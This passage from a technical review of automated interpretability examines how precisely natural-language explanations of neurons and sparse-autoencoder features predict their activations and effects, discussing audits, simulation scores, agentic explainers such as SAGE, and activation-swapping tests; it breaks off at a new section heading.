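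Other weak activations don't seem to depend on how closely the text is related to the main subject. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a feature, apparently for the space shuttle, whose weaker activations include "shuttle" in a context that isn't about space and "Enterprise" as the name of an aircraft carrier, which a space shuttle also had. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) finds that different activation strengths of a single neuron can correspond to different subjects. One neuron's lower activations include "Asia headquarters", from world news, and its higher ones include "database demand", from technology.

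Studies of image networks found much the same. In *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a neuron's description tended to fit the 0.1 percent of images that activated it most, but images in the top 1 and 5 percent were often "only slightly related". This result partly reflects the choice of test images, which included few examples of some concepts. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) examined the full range of activations for 128 randomly chosen units and found that only about 15 percent responded to related concepts across that range.

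Psychologists have measured something close to degrees of membership. In a 1975 study by Eleanor Rosch, described in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021), 209 English speakers rated how good an example each item was of its category on a scale from 1 to 7. People find a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for instance. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared such ratings with the internal representations of more than 40 language models. The models grouped items into roughly the same categories as people did. But when the researchers ranked items by how similar their representations were to that of the category name, the correlation with human typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models.

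Features from sparse autoencoders did no better. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared each item with its category, such as "robin" with "bird", mainly in a small Gemma model. They divided the number of features active for both words by the number active for either, and found essentially no correlation between this fraction and the human ratings.

Language models do learn something about typicality, though. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) found that the probabilities models output correlate significantly with typicality in nearly all categories. Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015) found in *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images* that image networks can also predict people's ratings of how typical a picture is of its category.

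None of these typicality studies tested how strongly a single neuron or feature responds. Shani and colleagues compared whole representations, and Bolik and colleagues recorded only whether each feature was active. A direct test would record how strongly a feature explained as "birds" activates on each of Rosch's birds and compare the order with the human ratings. For now, the evidence supports reading "related" as a rough guide to the stronger activations of some well-behaved features, but not as a scale that also holds for the weaker ones.

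### Is an exact explanation the wrong thing to ask for?

The discussion so far assumes that an explanation should determine what to predict. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) argues that such exactness is impossible. It draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that people learn words by using them in particular situations, and that "we can't tabulate strict rules for their use". A rule for applying "pizza" would need another rule to interpret it, and so on without end.

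Demichelis applies the same argument to neural networks. They learn from examples because engineers could not write down the rules, so he thinks it makes no sense to ask afterwards which rule a neuron follows. In his view we should settle for partial interpretations, and he adds that an explanation, like a map, has to leave things out to be useful.

He is probably right that no short phrase will capture everything a network does with the idea of pizza. But the neuron outputs a definite number for every token, even if nobody can describe its behaviour, so to test an explanation we only need to know which numbers it predicts. We can choose a boundary for "related" for that purpose without claiming to have found the word's true meaning. Wittgenstein accepted that people can draw a boundary for a special purpose. The regress of rules is also less of a problem in practice when a computer applies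 the rule, because a program that searches for the letters "pizza" gives the same answer each time, and nobody has to interpret the rule again for each new sentence.

The argument suggests that explanations could be improved in practice by illustrating "related" with examples, as people do when they teach a word. In "pizza and related food items, such as mozzarella and pepperoni but not lasagne", "related" probably means ingredients, and at least one Italian dish is excluded. But examples can't settle every case. Demichelis recalls the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's story of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit, and can't tell whether the word means the rabbit, its ears or something else. Someone who reads "mozzarella and pepperoni" faces a milder version of this problem, because they still have to guess whether flour counts.

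## Context dependence: "days of the week"

GPT-4 explained another neuron in GPT-2 XL as "days of the week". It is clear which words that covers, but Huang and colleagues found that the neuron tends not to fire for a day unless it follows the word "on". The neuron also fires consistently for internet platforms such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow "on".

The rule about "on" has exceptions. The neuron fired on "Wednesday" in "I have a music class every Wednesday evening", but not on "Thursday" in a sentence beginning "Thursday is usually reserved". It might respond to names that complete an "on" phrase without an article, which would cover both "on Tuesday" and "on Facebook". This guess doesn't explain "every Wednesday", but we could test it with "on Mars" and "on television".

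### Two kinds of dependence

"Context dependence" could refer to two different things here. The first is that the neuron's response depends on the surrounding text. Its activation on token $t$ is a function of the whole text up to that point,

$$a_t = a(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_t),$$

so "Thursday" can produce a high number after "on" and zero at the start of a sentence. This is a fact about the network, and it would remain true if nobody had written an explanation.

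The second is that the meaning of the explanation depends on who reads it and why. We can write the denotation of an explanation $E$ as $D_r(E)$, where $r$ is the reader's situation. Someone building a tool to find appointments in emails would take "days of the week" to include "Tues." but not the "Wednesday" in "Wednesday Addams". Someone studying how the model stores spellings might do the opposite.

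Either kind can occur without the other. A neuron that fired on every "Tuesday" in any sentence would not depend on the surrounding text, but readers could still disagree about whether "Tues." counts. Conversely, the explanation "the seven English day names, in full, directly after the word 'on'" leaves readers little to disagree about, although it describes a neuron that depends heavily on the surrounding text. English can therefore state this kind of condition, but GPT-4 left it out.

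Such omissions are easy to miss in a short phrase. "Days of the week" names a kind of word but not the circumstances in which the neuron responds to it, so readers have to guess them and may guess differently. "Responds to days of the week" could be a loose generalisation like "dogs bark", which is true even though many dogs are quiet at the moment. It could also mean that the neuron responds to every mention of a day. A person browsing for interesting neurons can accept the loose reading, but a person planning to edit the model probably needs the strict one.

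A hypothetical test shows the effect of the missing condition. It contains 40 days after "on", 40 days elsewhere, 20 platforms after "on" and 100 other words. The neuron fires 65 times, on all 60 of the days and platforms after "on" and on five of the other days.

| Explanation | Predicted activations | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 80 | 45 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
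| Days of the week after "on" | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Days of the week and internet platforms after "on" | 60 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The score in the first row also depends on the test sentences. If all 80 days followed "on", the same explanation would have a precision of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.89. The explanation doesn't specify which sentences to use, so whoever writes them partly determines the result. In Huang and colleagues' test, which found high error rates overall, GPT-3.5 wrote a sentence containing each example.

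Examples can preserve some of the context that a phrase loses. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) reports an experiment on features of image models in which GPT-5.6-Terra predicted which of two images would activate a feature more. Its predictions were more accurate when it was given the images that most activated the feature than when it was given a description of them, even though the same model had written the description.

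### One explanation for different functions

Two neurons can also have the same explanation but play different roles. Huang and colleagues give the hypothetical example of two neurons explained by "numerical values". One in the first layer might detect that a number is present, while one in a middle layer might help compare two numbers. This possibility affected how they tested explanations. For numbers, they used one task that required converting units and a second that required working out whether one year came before or after another.

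If both neurons fired on exactly the same numbers, "numerical values" would predict their activations equally well, but the explanation would be a poor guide for someone who wanted to stop the model from making mistakes in comparisons. Whether the explanation is good enough depends on what it is used for, even when everyone agrees on what counts as a number.

Shared labels are common. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that human experts had labelled in two language models. The features had only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1 percent of them shared a label with at least one other feature. For example, 101 features in 18 layers had the label "plural nouns".

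Identifying one feature out of 722 takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits of information. The labels supplied 6.65 bits on average. The remaining 2.85 bits amount to a choice among about $2^{2.85} \approx 7$ features.

Some of this sharing is harmless, because a model may represent plural nouns in much the same way in several layers. But the label "plural nouns" also leaves out differences between features that the experts recorded in their notes. One note mentions "algebra contexts", another "scientific contexts", and others describe features that predict "are" or "were". The experts could describe these conditions in English, but they left them out of the labels, which averaged about three words.

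McCann points out that detection can't expose the problem because it tests each explanation against one feature at a time. He proposes also testing whether a judge can use the explanation to tell text that activates one feature from text that activates a similar one, but he has not yet run this test. If "plural nouns" described both features equally well, it would score about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

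### Dependence on the dataset

An explainer sees only passages from a particular collection of text, and a different collection can suggest a different explanation. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), before anyone used GPT-4 as an explainer. They studied BERT, an earlier language model from Google, and used "neurons" to mean the 768 numbers in its final summary of a sentence, rather than units of a feed-forward network.

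Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 was most active on questions about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it was most active on ones like "On 20 August 2010, Queen's manager Jim Beach put out a Newsletter". In the top examples from novels, characters pulled a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat. Each collection would have supported a different, confident explanation of the neuron.

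The team examined 25 randomly chosen neurons. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14 percent of random sets. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Results for random directions were similar.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. First, the collections occupy different regions of BERT's internal space, so their strongest examples do too. Second, BERT puts similar sentences close together, so the strongest examples in a collection may resemble one another even if the neuron doesn't represent what they share. Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another found 23 in 24.

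Which sentences activate a neuron "most" depends on the collection we search, just as whether Partee's snowman is "really tall" depends on the standard of comparison. "Questions about the meaning of songs" could be a true description of neuron 221's strongest activations on Quora. But the explanation doesn't mention Quora, so it can easily mislead readers into thinking it describes the neuron's strongest activations on any text.

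Some patterns did hold across collections. The team tested whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9 percent, still thousands of pairs, in all four.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that the problem may be smaller for neurons that predict one specific next token, and for large, mixed text datasets such as the Pile. It acknowledges that a neuron could still reach its highest activation in only one kind of text.

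In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) measure how stable neuron labels are in image models. They draw 100 random samples from the same set of images, label the neuron once for each sample, and report the labels that together account for at least 95 of the results. If no single label reaches 95, the reader gets several candidates. This method reveals labels that depend on a few images that happened to be sampled, but it can't replace testing on a different dataset, because a hundred samples of Quora questions would probably all produce a label about songs.

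An explanation with a high score may still depend on the original examples. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) checks whether newly generated text activates a feature. Eight of the features it studied had explanation scores above 0.9, yet the new text failed to activate them. For three of the eight, this may be because the relevant words came at the very start of the new passages. If so, the explanations also needed to specify where in a passage the words must appear.

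### Settling the meaning by conversation

People manage with context-dependent language because they can ask each other what they mean. If a colleague says that a neuron responds to days of the week, you can ask whether that includes "Tues." or whether the day's position in the sentence matters. Huang and colleagues think people would naturally discuss an explanation this way if a lot depended on it. The methods of 2023 didn't allow this, and Huang and colleagues add that it would be cumbersome anyway for people who want to use the explanations in further work. That seems right, since there are more than 300,000 explanations.

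A colleague can usually answer "Did you mean to include abbreviations?" because the answer depends on what they meant. GPT-4 wrote its phrase from a few passages, possibly without accounting for abbreviations. If we asked it now, we would get a new guess about the neuron. Asking can clarify what an explanation means, but we would need new activations to find out whether the neuron fires on "Tues."

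Newer systems collect those activations. They propose, test and revise explanations, so they could in principle discover the missing "on" without being asked.

### SAGE

In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built such a system for sparse autoencoder features. The system uses GPT-5 for every step that requires a language model. GPT-5 is given the ten passages that activate a feature most, writes four hypotheses about the feature, and then writes a short text to test each one. The system runs each text through the model under study and records the feature's activation.

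GPT-5 then accepts the hypothesis if the activation is as strong as predicted, rewrites it if it is partly right, and rejects it if it fails repeatedly. If a result flatly contradicts the prediction, GPT-5 can keep the hypothesis for now and test it on a different text. At the end, it combines the accepted hypotheses into a final explanation, which can have several parts if the feature responds to several things.

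Han and colleagues tested ten features in each of four layers of three models, 120 in all. They compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method, which generates an explanation in a single pass, and used GPT-5 for both. For "generative accuracy", a language model writes sentences based on the explanation, and a sentence counts as a success if its activation of the feature is more than half the highest activation in the original ten passages. "Predictive accuracy" is a simulation score on passages the explainer wasn't given. The table gives averages over the four layers.

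| Model | Generative accuracy, Neuronpedia | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Predictive accuracy, Neuronpedia | Predictive accuracy, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Generative accuracy roughly doubled, but predictive accuracy rose much less. We would expect this if SAGE mostly makes explanations narrower, since narrow explanations tend to score better on newly written text. SAGE also searches for explanations by writing text and checking whether it activates the feature, so generative accuracy measures almost exactly what the search selects for.

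For example, Neuronpedia described one feature as "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the explanation to "can't". Neuronpedia described another feature in terms of thread safety and locks in computer code, but didn't make clear whether other locks counted. When "He turned the lock on the door" didn't activate the feature, SAGE added that uses of "lock" in ordinary language don't activate it, which is the kind of condition missing from "days of the week".

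SAGE would probably find that "Thursday" at the start of a sentence doesn't activate the neuron, because that is a natural test of "days of the week". It could easily miss "on Facebook", because the explanation gives no reason to test that phrase unless it appears in the ten original passages. Huang and colleagues found such cases by searching a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron. Testing an explanation on examples derived from it is much better for finding false alarms than for finding activations the explanation doesn't cover.

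### Are the explanations more precise or just better?

SAGE's change from "n't" to "can't" replaced a fairly precise but wrong explanation with a different hypothesis that fits the neuron more closely. More precise wording would have kept the same claim and left fewer possible readings.

The new wording in the lock example both corrects an omission and clarifies a case that the old phrase left open. But some of SAGE's new wording is itself vague. The full explanation for "can't" mentions "moderate activations with occasional spillover" without specifying what spills over or how often. Some of the precision may also come from SAGE's instructions to GPT-5 to write "English -tion suffixes" rather than "English words". Han and colleagues varied the number of starting hypotheses, but they did not report what happens if GPT-5 gets the same instructions but cannot run tests.

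*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. Its system tests each hypothesis on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. The first explanation of one feature was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The final explanation was informal French in discussions of the same subject, so the first had missed the language of the text. A revised explanation ranked first for 64 to 83 percent of features, depending on the language model that wrote it. However, up to four revisions competed with one original, and with four, a random ranking would put a revision first 80 percent of the time. The French example is therefore more persuasive than the percentages.

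*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different problem, which is that one explanation may combine several conditions. GPT-4o splits a long description into single conditions, and the system groups similar ones. GPT-4o then rewrites a representative of each group for up to five rounds, guided by how well a simulator can predict activations from each version. Correlations between predicted and actual activations were about 0.05 to 0.10 higher with the rewriting than without it in three models, with 200 neurons tested in each layer.

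The rewriting sometimes makes an explanation clearer. For example, "The '#' symbol appears in Python code comments" became a condition about "#" marking the start of a comment, which excludes a "#" in the middle of one. But the rewriting also added "particularly in code diffs" to a condition about the plus sign. That phrase is unclear in the same way as "particularly related to Shanghai".

Another neuron ended up with three explanations: the token "Rolla", towns associated with notable institutions, and towns anywhere in the world "irrespective of context". Rolla is a town in Missouri with a university, so the third explanation covers the first two. If the third is correct, the first two can only describe where the neuron responds more strongly, but their wording doesn't make this clear. A better correlation shows that the simulator predicted more accurately from the new words, but people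 could still find them just as unclear.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, a system for image classifiers by Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), chooses labels from a fixed list and doesn't reword them. It generates images from each label, measures how many strongly activate the neuron, and discards labels that score below the average. For one neuron, 98 percent of the images generated from "Curly Dense Coat" strongly activated it, compared with 26 percent for "Small Round Beards".

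For one classifier, the labels that passed the final check averaged 86.29 percent, against 57.91 percent for CLIP-Dissect, an older labelling method. Without the check, the new system averaged 72.87 percent, so nearly half of its advantage comes from removing weak labels before computing the average. The check is a sensible way to reject a bad hypothesis, but it doesn't make a label like "Curly Dense Coat" any less vague.

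These systems therefore mostly find better hypotheses. The wording becomes more precise when a test happens to reveal a boundary and the explainer writes it down, as with the lock on the door. The tests can be more useful to a reader than the final phrase. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando keep the test texts and activations with each hypothesis, so a reader can check whether the system tried an unclear case. Users can also ask the system in plain English to refine an explanation, which allows some of the back-and-forth that was impossible in 2023.

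None of this guarantees that a different model or a person will understand the phrase as GPT-5 does. In SAGE, GPT-5 writes the explanation, decides which texts would test it and judges the results. If GPT-5 always takes "specifically periods" to mean "only periods", it will never write a test that reveals the other reading.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about language models judging their own explanations. Their software therefore involves a researcher, who sees explanations from three explainers beside the activating passages and several scores. The researcher labels a small number of features, and a classifier extends those labels to the rest. In a case study with three experts, this method covered 16,384 features.

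Two of the available labels are for explanations that miss something the passages share. "Missed Syntax" covers surface patterns such as a common prefix, and "Missed Context" covers patterns such as topic or tone. The omission of "on" doesn't clearly belong under either label, because "on" is a surface pattern in the text around the day. Two researchers could notice the same omission and label it differently.

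## A test of 300 explanations as predictions of activation

Huang and colleagues discuss the explanations about periods, pizza and days of the week as part of a larger audit of whether neurons fire when GPT-4's explanations imply they should. The results allow a rough estimate of how much of the error in the explanations comes from the use of English.

### From a phrase to a list of strings

Huang and colleagues treat an explanation's denotation as a set of strings because a language model works only with text. For "years between 2000 and 2003", the set contains "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", as well as "the year before 2002" and infinitely many other descriptions of the same years. They can't test an infinite set, so they use a finite list instead, such as the four numerals. The test is partial because a neuron could respond to every numeral but not to "the year before 2002".

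Let $D(E)$ be the list for an explanation $E$, and let $Q$ be all the strings in the test, including some that should not activate the neuron, such as "pizza". The explanation is right about a neuron with activation $a$ if

$$a(q) > 0 \ \text{ if and only if } \ q \in D(E), \quad \text{for every } q \in Q.$$

A Type I error occurs when the explanation predicts an activation that doesn't happen, for example if the neuron stays silent on "2001". A Type II error occurs when the neuron fires on something outside the list, such as "pizza". Type I errors lower precision and Type II errors lower recall:

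$$\text{Precision} = \frac{|\{q \in Q : q \in D(E) \text{ and } a(q) > 0\}|}{|\{q \in Q : q \in D(E)\}|}$$

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{|\{q \in Q : q \in D(E) \text{ and } a(q) > 0\}|}{|\{q \in Q : a(q) > 0\}|}$$

The vertical bars give the number of strings in a set. When a string has several tokens, the highest activation among them counts.

Setting the threshold at zero lowers recall, because a faint response to an unrelated word counts as a full error, even though GPT-4 wrote the explanation from the strongest activations. It also raises precision, because a faint response to a word on the list counts as a success.

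### The sample and the results

Huang and colleagues chose their 300 explanations at random from the 1,700 or so with a simulation score of at least 0.8. To look for Type I errors, they used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that each explanation covers and write a sentence around each one. To look for Type II errors, they searched a large body of text for examples that activated the neuron, then used GPT-3.5 to classify whether the explanation covers each one.

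GPT-3.5 therefore had to interpret the English. The prompt for the second task asked whether each word was "related to the definition", and "related" is again vague. In the paper's sample prompt, GPT-3.5 sorted 20 words for the explanation "color-related words". It accepted "green", "brown", "silver", "white" and "blue" and rejected the other 15, including "phoenix", "north", "narrow" and "opened". The team then checked the test sentences by hand and removed any that were wrong or ambiguous.

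The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, so about a third of the strings they covered did not activate the neurons. Their average recall was 0.50, so they did not cover about half of the strings that activated the neurons. Their average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the team paired explanations with random neurons, so the explanations do contain information about their neurons.

The correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1, which suggests that among explanations scoring above 0.8, a higher score is no reason to trust an explanation more. This doesn't show that simulation scores are worthless in general. All 300 explanations scored between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little variation to correlate with F1, and each precision figure was estimated from only about 20 strings. With 300 neurons, a correlation of −0.1 is also hard to distinguish from zero.

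The team also tested whether several neurons with similar explanations would match a concept better than one. They trained a linear probe, which gives each neuron's activation a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

The probe predicts that a string is on the list when $f(x)$ is above zero. The table compares the average F1 for neurons with the most similar explanations with that for randomly chosen neurons.

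| Neurons | Similar explanations | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 1, without a probe | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With a single neuron, the probe can only move the threshold or reverse the direction of the prediction. This raised F1 only from 0.56 to 0.60, so setting the threshold at zero probably didn't cause most of the errors.

Choosing 16 neurons by their explanations was hardly better than choosing them at random. Huang and colleagues suggest that most of the relevant neurons were already in the smaller groups. It could also be that information about common concepts is spread so widely through a layer that almost any 16 neurons contain a good deal of it.

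### Why high simulation scores missed the errors

Huang and colleagues show that a bad explanation can get a perfect simulation score. If a neuron fires only on "2000" but its explanation is "years 2000 and 2001", the explanation has a precision of 0.50 in a test with equal numbers of each year.

The simulation score uses ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. The five strongest contain "2000", which the explanation predicts correctly. The error will appear only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If a share $p$ of all passages contain it, the probability that all five random passages lack it is $(1-p)^5$, so the probability that at least one has it is

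$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p.$$

If $p$ is 0.1 percent, this comes to about 0.5 percent. The other 99.5 percent of the time, the random passages don't reveal the error, and the explanation can score 1.00.

This calculation ignores the possibility that one of the five strongest passages also mentions "2001", which could reveal the error. A passage that mentions "2000" is more likely than most to mention "2001" too. But a single counterexample doesn't lower the score much. Suppose the ten passages have 640 tokens in all, the neuron fires equally strongly on five mentions of "2000", and "2001" appears once. A simulator that predicts 10 for all six mentions and 0 for everything else still scores 0.91.

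The problem comes from how the passages are chosen, since correlation itself can detect an explanation that is too broad. If a neuron fires rarely and the simulator predicts either a fixed activation or none, the correlation over a large random sample of text is approximately

$$\rho \approx \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}.$$

If "2000" and "2001" are equally common, the explanation in the example would score $\sqrt{0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.71$ and miss the cutoff of 0.8. If the audit's average precision and recall also held for ordinary text, an explanation with those averages would score about 0.57.

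Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, confirmed this with an experiment on neurons from image and language models. They took a correct list of the inputs that contain a concept and doubled its length by adding random inputs that don't contain it, which imitates an explanation that is far too broad. A good measure should give the longer list a lower score. Correlation over a uniform sample gave a lower score for 99.9 percent of neurons, and F1 for 99.8 percent. When half of the sample came from the strongest activations, correlation gave a lower score for only 60 percent. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that this kind of sampling explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for explanations with very high simulation scores.

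EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives a more realistic example of the same bias, in which a feature activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it covers every activation in the passages where the feature activates most strongly, and a few random passages are unlikely to contain "stop" in another context.

An explanation can also score well despite low recall if it omits things that activate the neuron only weakly. If a neuron responds most strongly to colours and more weakly to place names, the five strongest passages will all be about colours. An explanation that mentions only colours will then do well, because any weak activations on place names in the random passages will have little effect on the correlation.

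### Swapping activations between prompts

Even if an explanation predicts a neuron's activations perfectly, the rest of the model may not use them. A neuron could fire whenever a year is mentioned without helping the model answer questions about years. Huang and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they changed activations and checked whether the model's answers changed.

For example, GPT-2 XL might complete "The year after 2000 is" with "2001" and "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". The researchers run the first prompt, the source, and record the neuron's activation. They run the second prompt, the base, but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one. If the neuron passes the year in the prompt to the rest of the model, the answer should change from "2024" to "2001". If the answer is still "2024", the neuron doesn't have that role in this task.

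In symbols, let $M(s)$ be the model's run on the source $s$, and $z$ the neuron's activation in that run. $M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)$ is the run on the base $b$ with the activation set to $z$, and $\tau$ picks out the answer. The explanation passes if, for every pair of prompts,

$$\tau(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)) = \tau(M(s)).$$

One neuron in a large network rarely controls an answer by itself, so the team also swapped the activations of many neurons at once. They chose six concepts that cover about 80,000 of the explanations, or 27 percent, and for each concept, two tasks that GPT-2 XL could already do.

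| Concept | Share of explanations | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Converting units; comparing numbers |
| Verbs | 9% | Choosing a tense; telling transitive verbs from intransitive ones |
| Locations | 4% | Naming a country's capital; naming a landmark's city |
| Names of people | 1% | Choosing "he" or "she"; naming a person's position |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Choosing a tense; naming the next day |
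| Plurals | 0.1% | Matching a verb to its subject; matching a pronoun to its noun |

For each task, the team made 256 pairs of prompts and ranked the neurons in three ways. The first ranking used the scores of GPT-4's explanations for the concept, the second was random, and the third ordered neurons by how selectively they fired on the relevant words in the test prompts. They swapped the top 1 percent of neurons in each ranking, then larger shares up to 100 percent, and counted how often the answer changed as predicted.

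Neurons chosen by explanation did about as well as random ones on most tasks. The exception was numbers, where they did better than random ones but much worse than neurons chosen by activation. Huang and colleagues conclude that someone who used the explanations to decide which parts of the model to edit would do about as well by choosing at random.

The neurons chosen by activation had an advantage because the team picked them using the same prompts as the test. Their success still shows that the explanations missed relevant neurons. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons that responded most selectively accounted for 80 percent of the effect of swapping the whole layer. But the team found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

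Bills and colleagues had already warned that their explanations do not cover a neuron's effects. They point out that a neuron that activates on periods could signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or help count sentences. "Periods" would be a correct explanation in both cases. The swapping test therefore shows that the explanations are a poor guide to editing the model, but it doesn't show that they describe the activating text incorrectly.

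### How much of the error comes from English?

Removing the ambiguous sentences left few unclear cases in the test. Huang and colleagues judged more than 95 percent of the generated sentences to be valid. The method also avoided borderline cases, because a model asked to list 20 colour words will usually write "violet" and "pink" before "salmon".

Most of the errors that Huang and colleagues print are also clear. The neuron explained as "reflexive pronouns related to people or entities" fired on "themselves" but not on "herself". The neuron explained as "years, specifically four-digit years" fired on "1959" but not on "2003", which fits the explanation on every reasonable reading of "specifically". Another neuron's explanation ended in "specifically names related to mathematicians, scientists, and artists", but the neuron did not fire on Stephen Hawking's name.

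A few of the explanations tested were ambiguous. For the explanation "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking", GPT-3.5's 20 examples included both "disregard" and "forgive", presumably because "overlooking" a mistake can mean failing to notice it or excusing it. If the neuron responds to only one of these meanings, the other will produce errors caused by the ambiguity of the English word. Of the 20 examples, though, only "forgive" clearly depends on the sense of excusing.

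Explanations about form had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. If the limits of English caused this whole gap of 0.16, they would account for about two-fifths of the 0.38 by which the other explanations fall short of perfect precision. This is a rough upper estimate, and the true share is probably smaller, since part of the gap may arise because the neurons with explanations about form are simpler.

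English is an even less likely cause of the low recall. Most of the activations that the explanations failed to predict were on text with no clear relation to the explanation, though this text often had a coherent subject of its own. "Opened" is not a borderline colour word, so a more careful definition of "color-related" would not cover it. More likely, the neuron is polysemantic and GPT-4 described only one of the things it responds to, although an English explanation could list several.

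Huang and colleagues inspected 100 explanations with Type II errors and found at least six cases where the neuron fired on the opposite of what its explanation described. A neuron explained by the word "below" and related phrases also fired on "above", and one explained by words for continuation fired on "ended".

They looked more closely at one of these neurons, which GPT-4 had explained as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". They wrote pairs of sentences that differed mainly in one adjective, such as a pandemic with a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy, or a "tiny" or "enormous" dinosaur. The neuron's activations had a similar distribution for both kinds of adjective.

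"Minor" does not include "drastic", so the explanation is clear but wrong. The ordinary English phrase "adjectives for how large or important something is" would fit much better. The most strongly activating passages given to GPT-4 probably described only small things, so it had no evidence that large ones would also activate the neuron.

On this evidence, most of the errors come from the neurons and the explainer. But the audit measured how often explanations fail after someone has chosen a reading and removed the unclear sentences. A person who has only the phrase must also guess the reading, and the F1 of 0.56 doesn't include the mistakes they might make.

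### Newer models and explainers

GPT-2 XL has only 1.5 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to newer designs. A current explainer might not have the same precision (0.64) and recall (0.50), and results for features might differ from those for neurons.

The sampling argument doesn't depend on the model, so it still applies wherever half of the test passages are drawn from those with the strongest activations. Simulation scores are still in use. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses one as one of its four measures, with Google's Gemini Flash as the simulator.

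Han and colleagues and He and colleagues use generative accuracy, a recent measure that is close to precision, one half of the 2023 test. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend combining such tests with a measure of recall on existing text, as Huang and colleagues did.

Later work supports the finding that explanations based on activating text predict a neuron's effects poorly. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on features and neurons in newer models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. The researchers amplified a feature while the model continued an open-ended prompt such as "I think". Using only the feature's description, a second model then had to pick which of three sets of text came from amplifying that feature. Descriptions written from activating text generally did worse than descriptions written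 from the words that the feature makes more likely.

Both kinds of description can be right. One feature activates mainly on text about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it promotes the idea of war. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that it promotes war in social and business settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". An explanation based on only one kind of evidence would leave out either the text that activates the feature or the effect of amplifying it. Combining both kinds gave the best descriptions overall.

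*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) compared how selectively ten features respond to particular names with how much the model's performance drops without them. More selective features tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56. With only ten features, a correlation that strong would arise by chance roughly one time in ten, so the evidence for a negative relationship is weak. Still, the result doesn't support the assumption that the most selective features matter most.

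The 2023 search found no single neuron that changes the model's behaviour, but one has since been found in a newer model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers 50 questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. They scaled the activation of one neuron and changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

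Arora and colleagues found this neuron by estimating how much each neuron contributed to the answer, so its explanation played no part in the initial search. In the Dallas example, the search returned 257 neurons, and they hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. The example shows that a neuron can have both a sensible description and a strong effect, but not how often the two occur together. The neuron's automatic description was "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", which gives the word it responds to but not the neuron's effect on the next word. The researchers put it in a group they labelled "say a capital".

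## What a language model's score shows about an explanation

Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to decide which strings an explanation covers. Automated scoring always needs a language model to interpret the explanation, because a phrase such as "days of the week" doesn't produce numbers by itself. The predictions depend on that interpretation, so the score depends on the neuron, the wording, the interpreting model and the test text. We can learn about the wording from the score only if we hold the other three fixed or show that they made little difference.

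### Scoring well without the explanation

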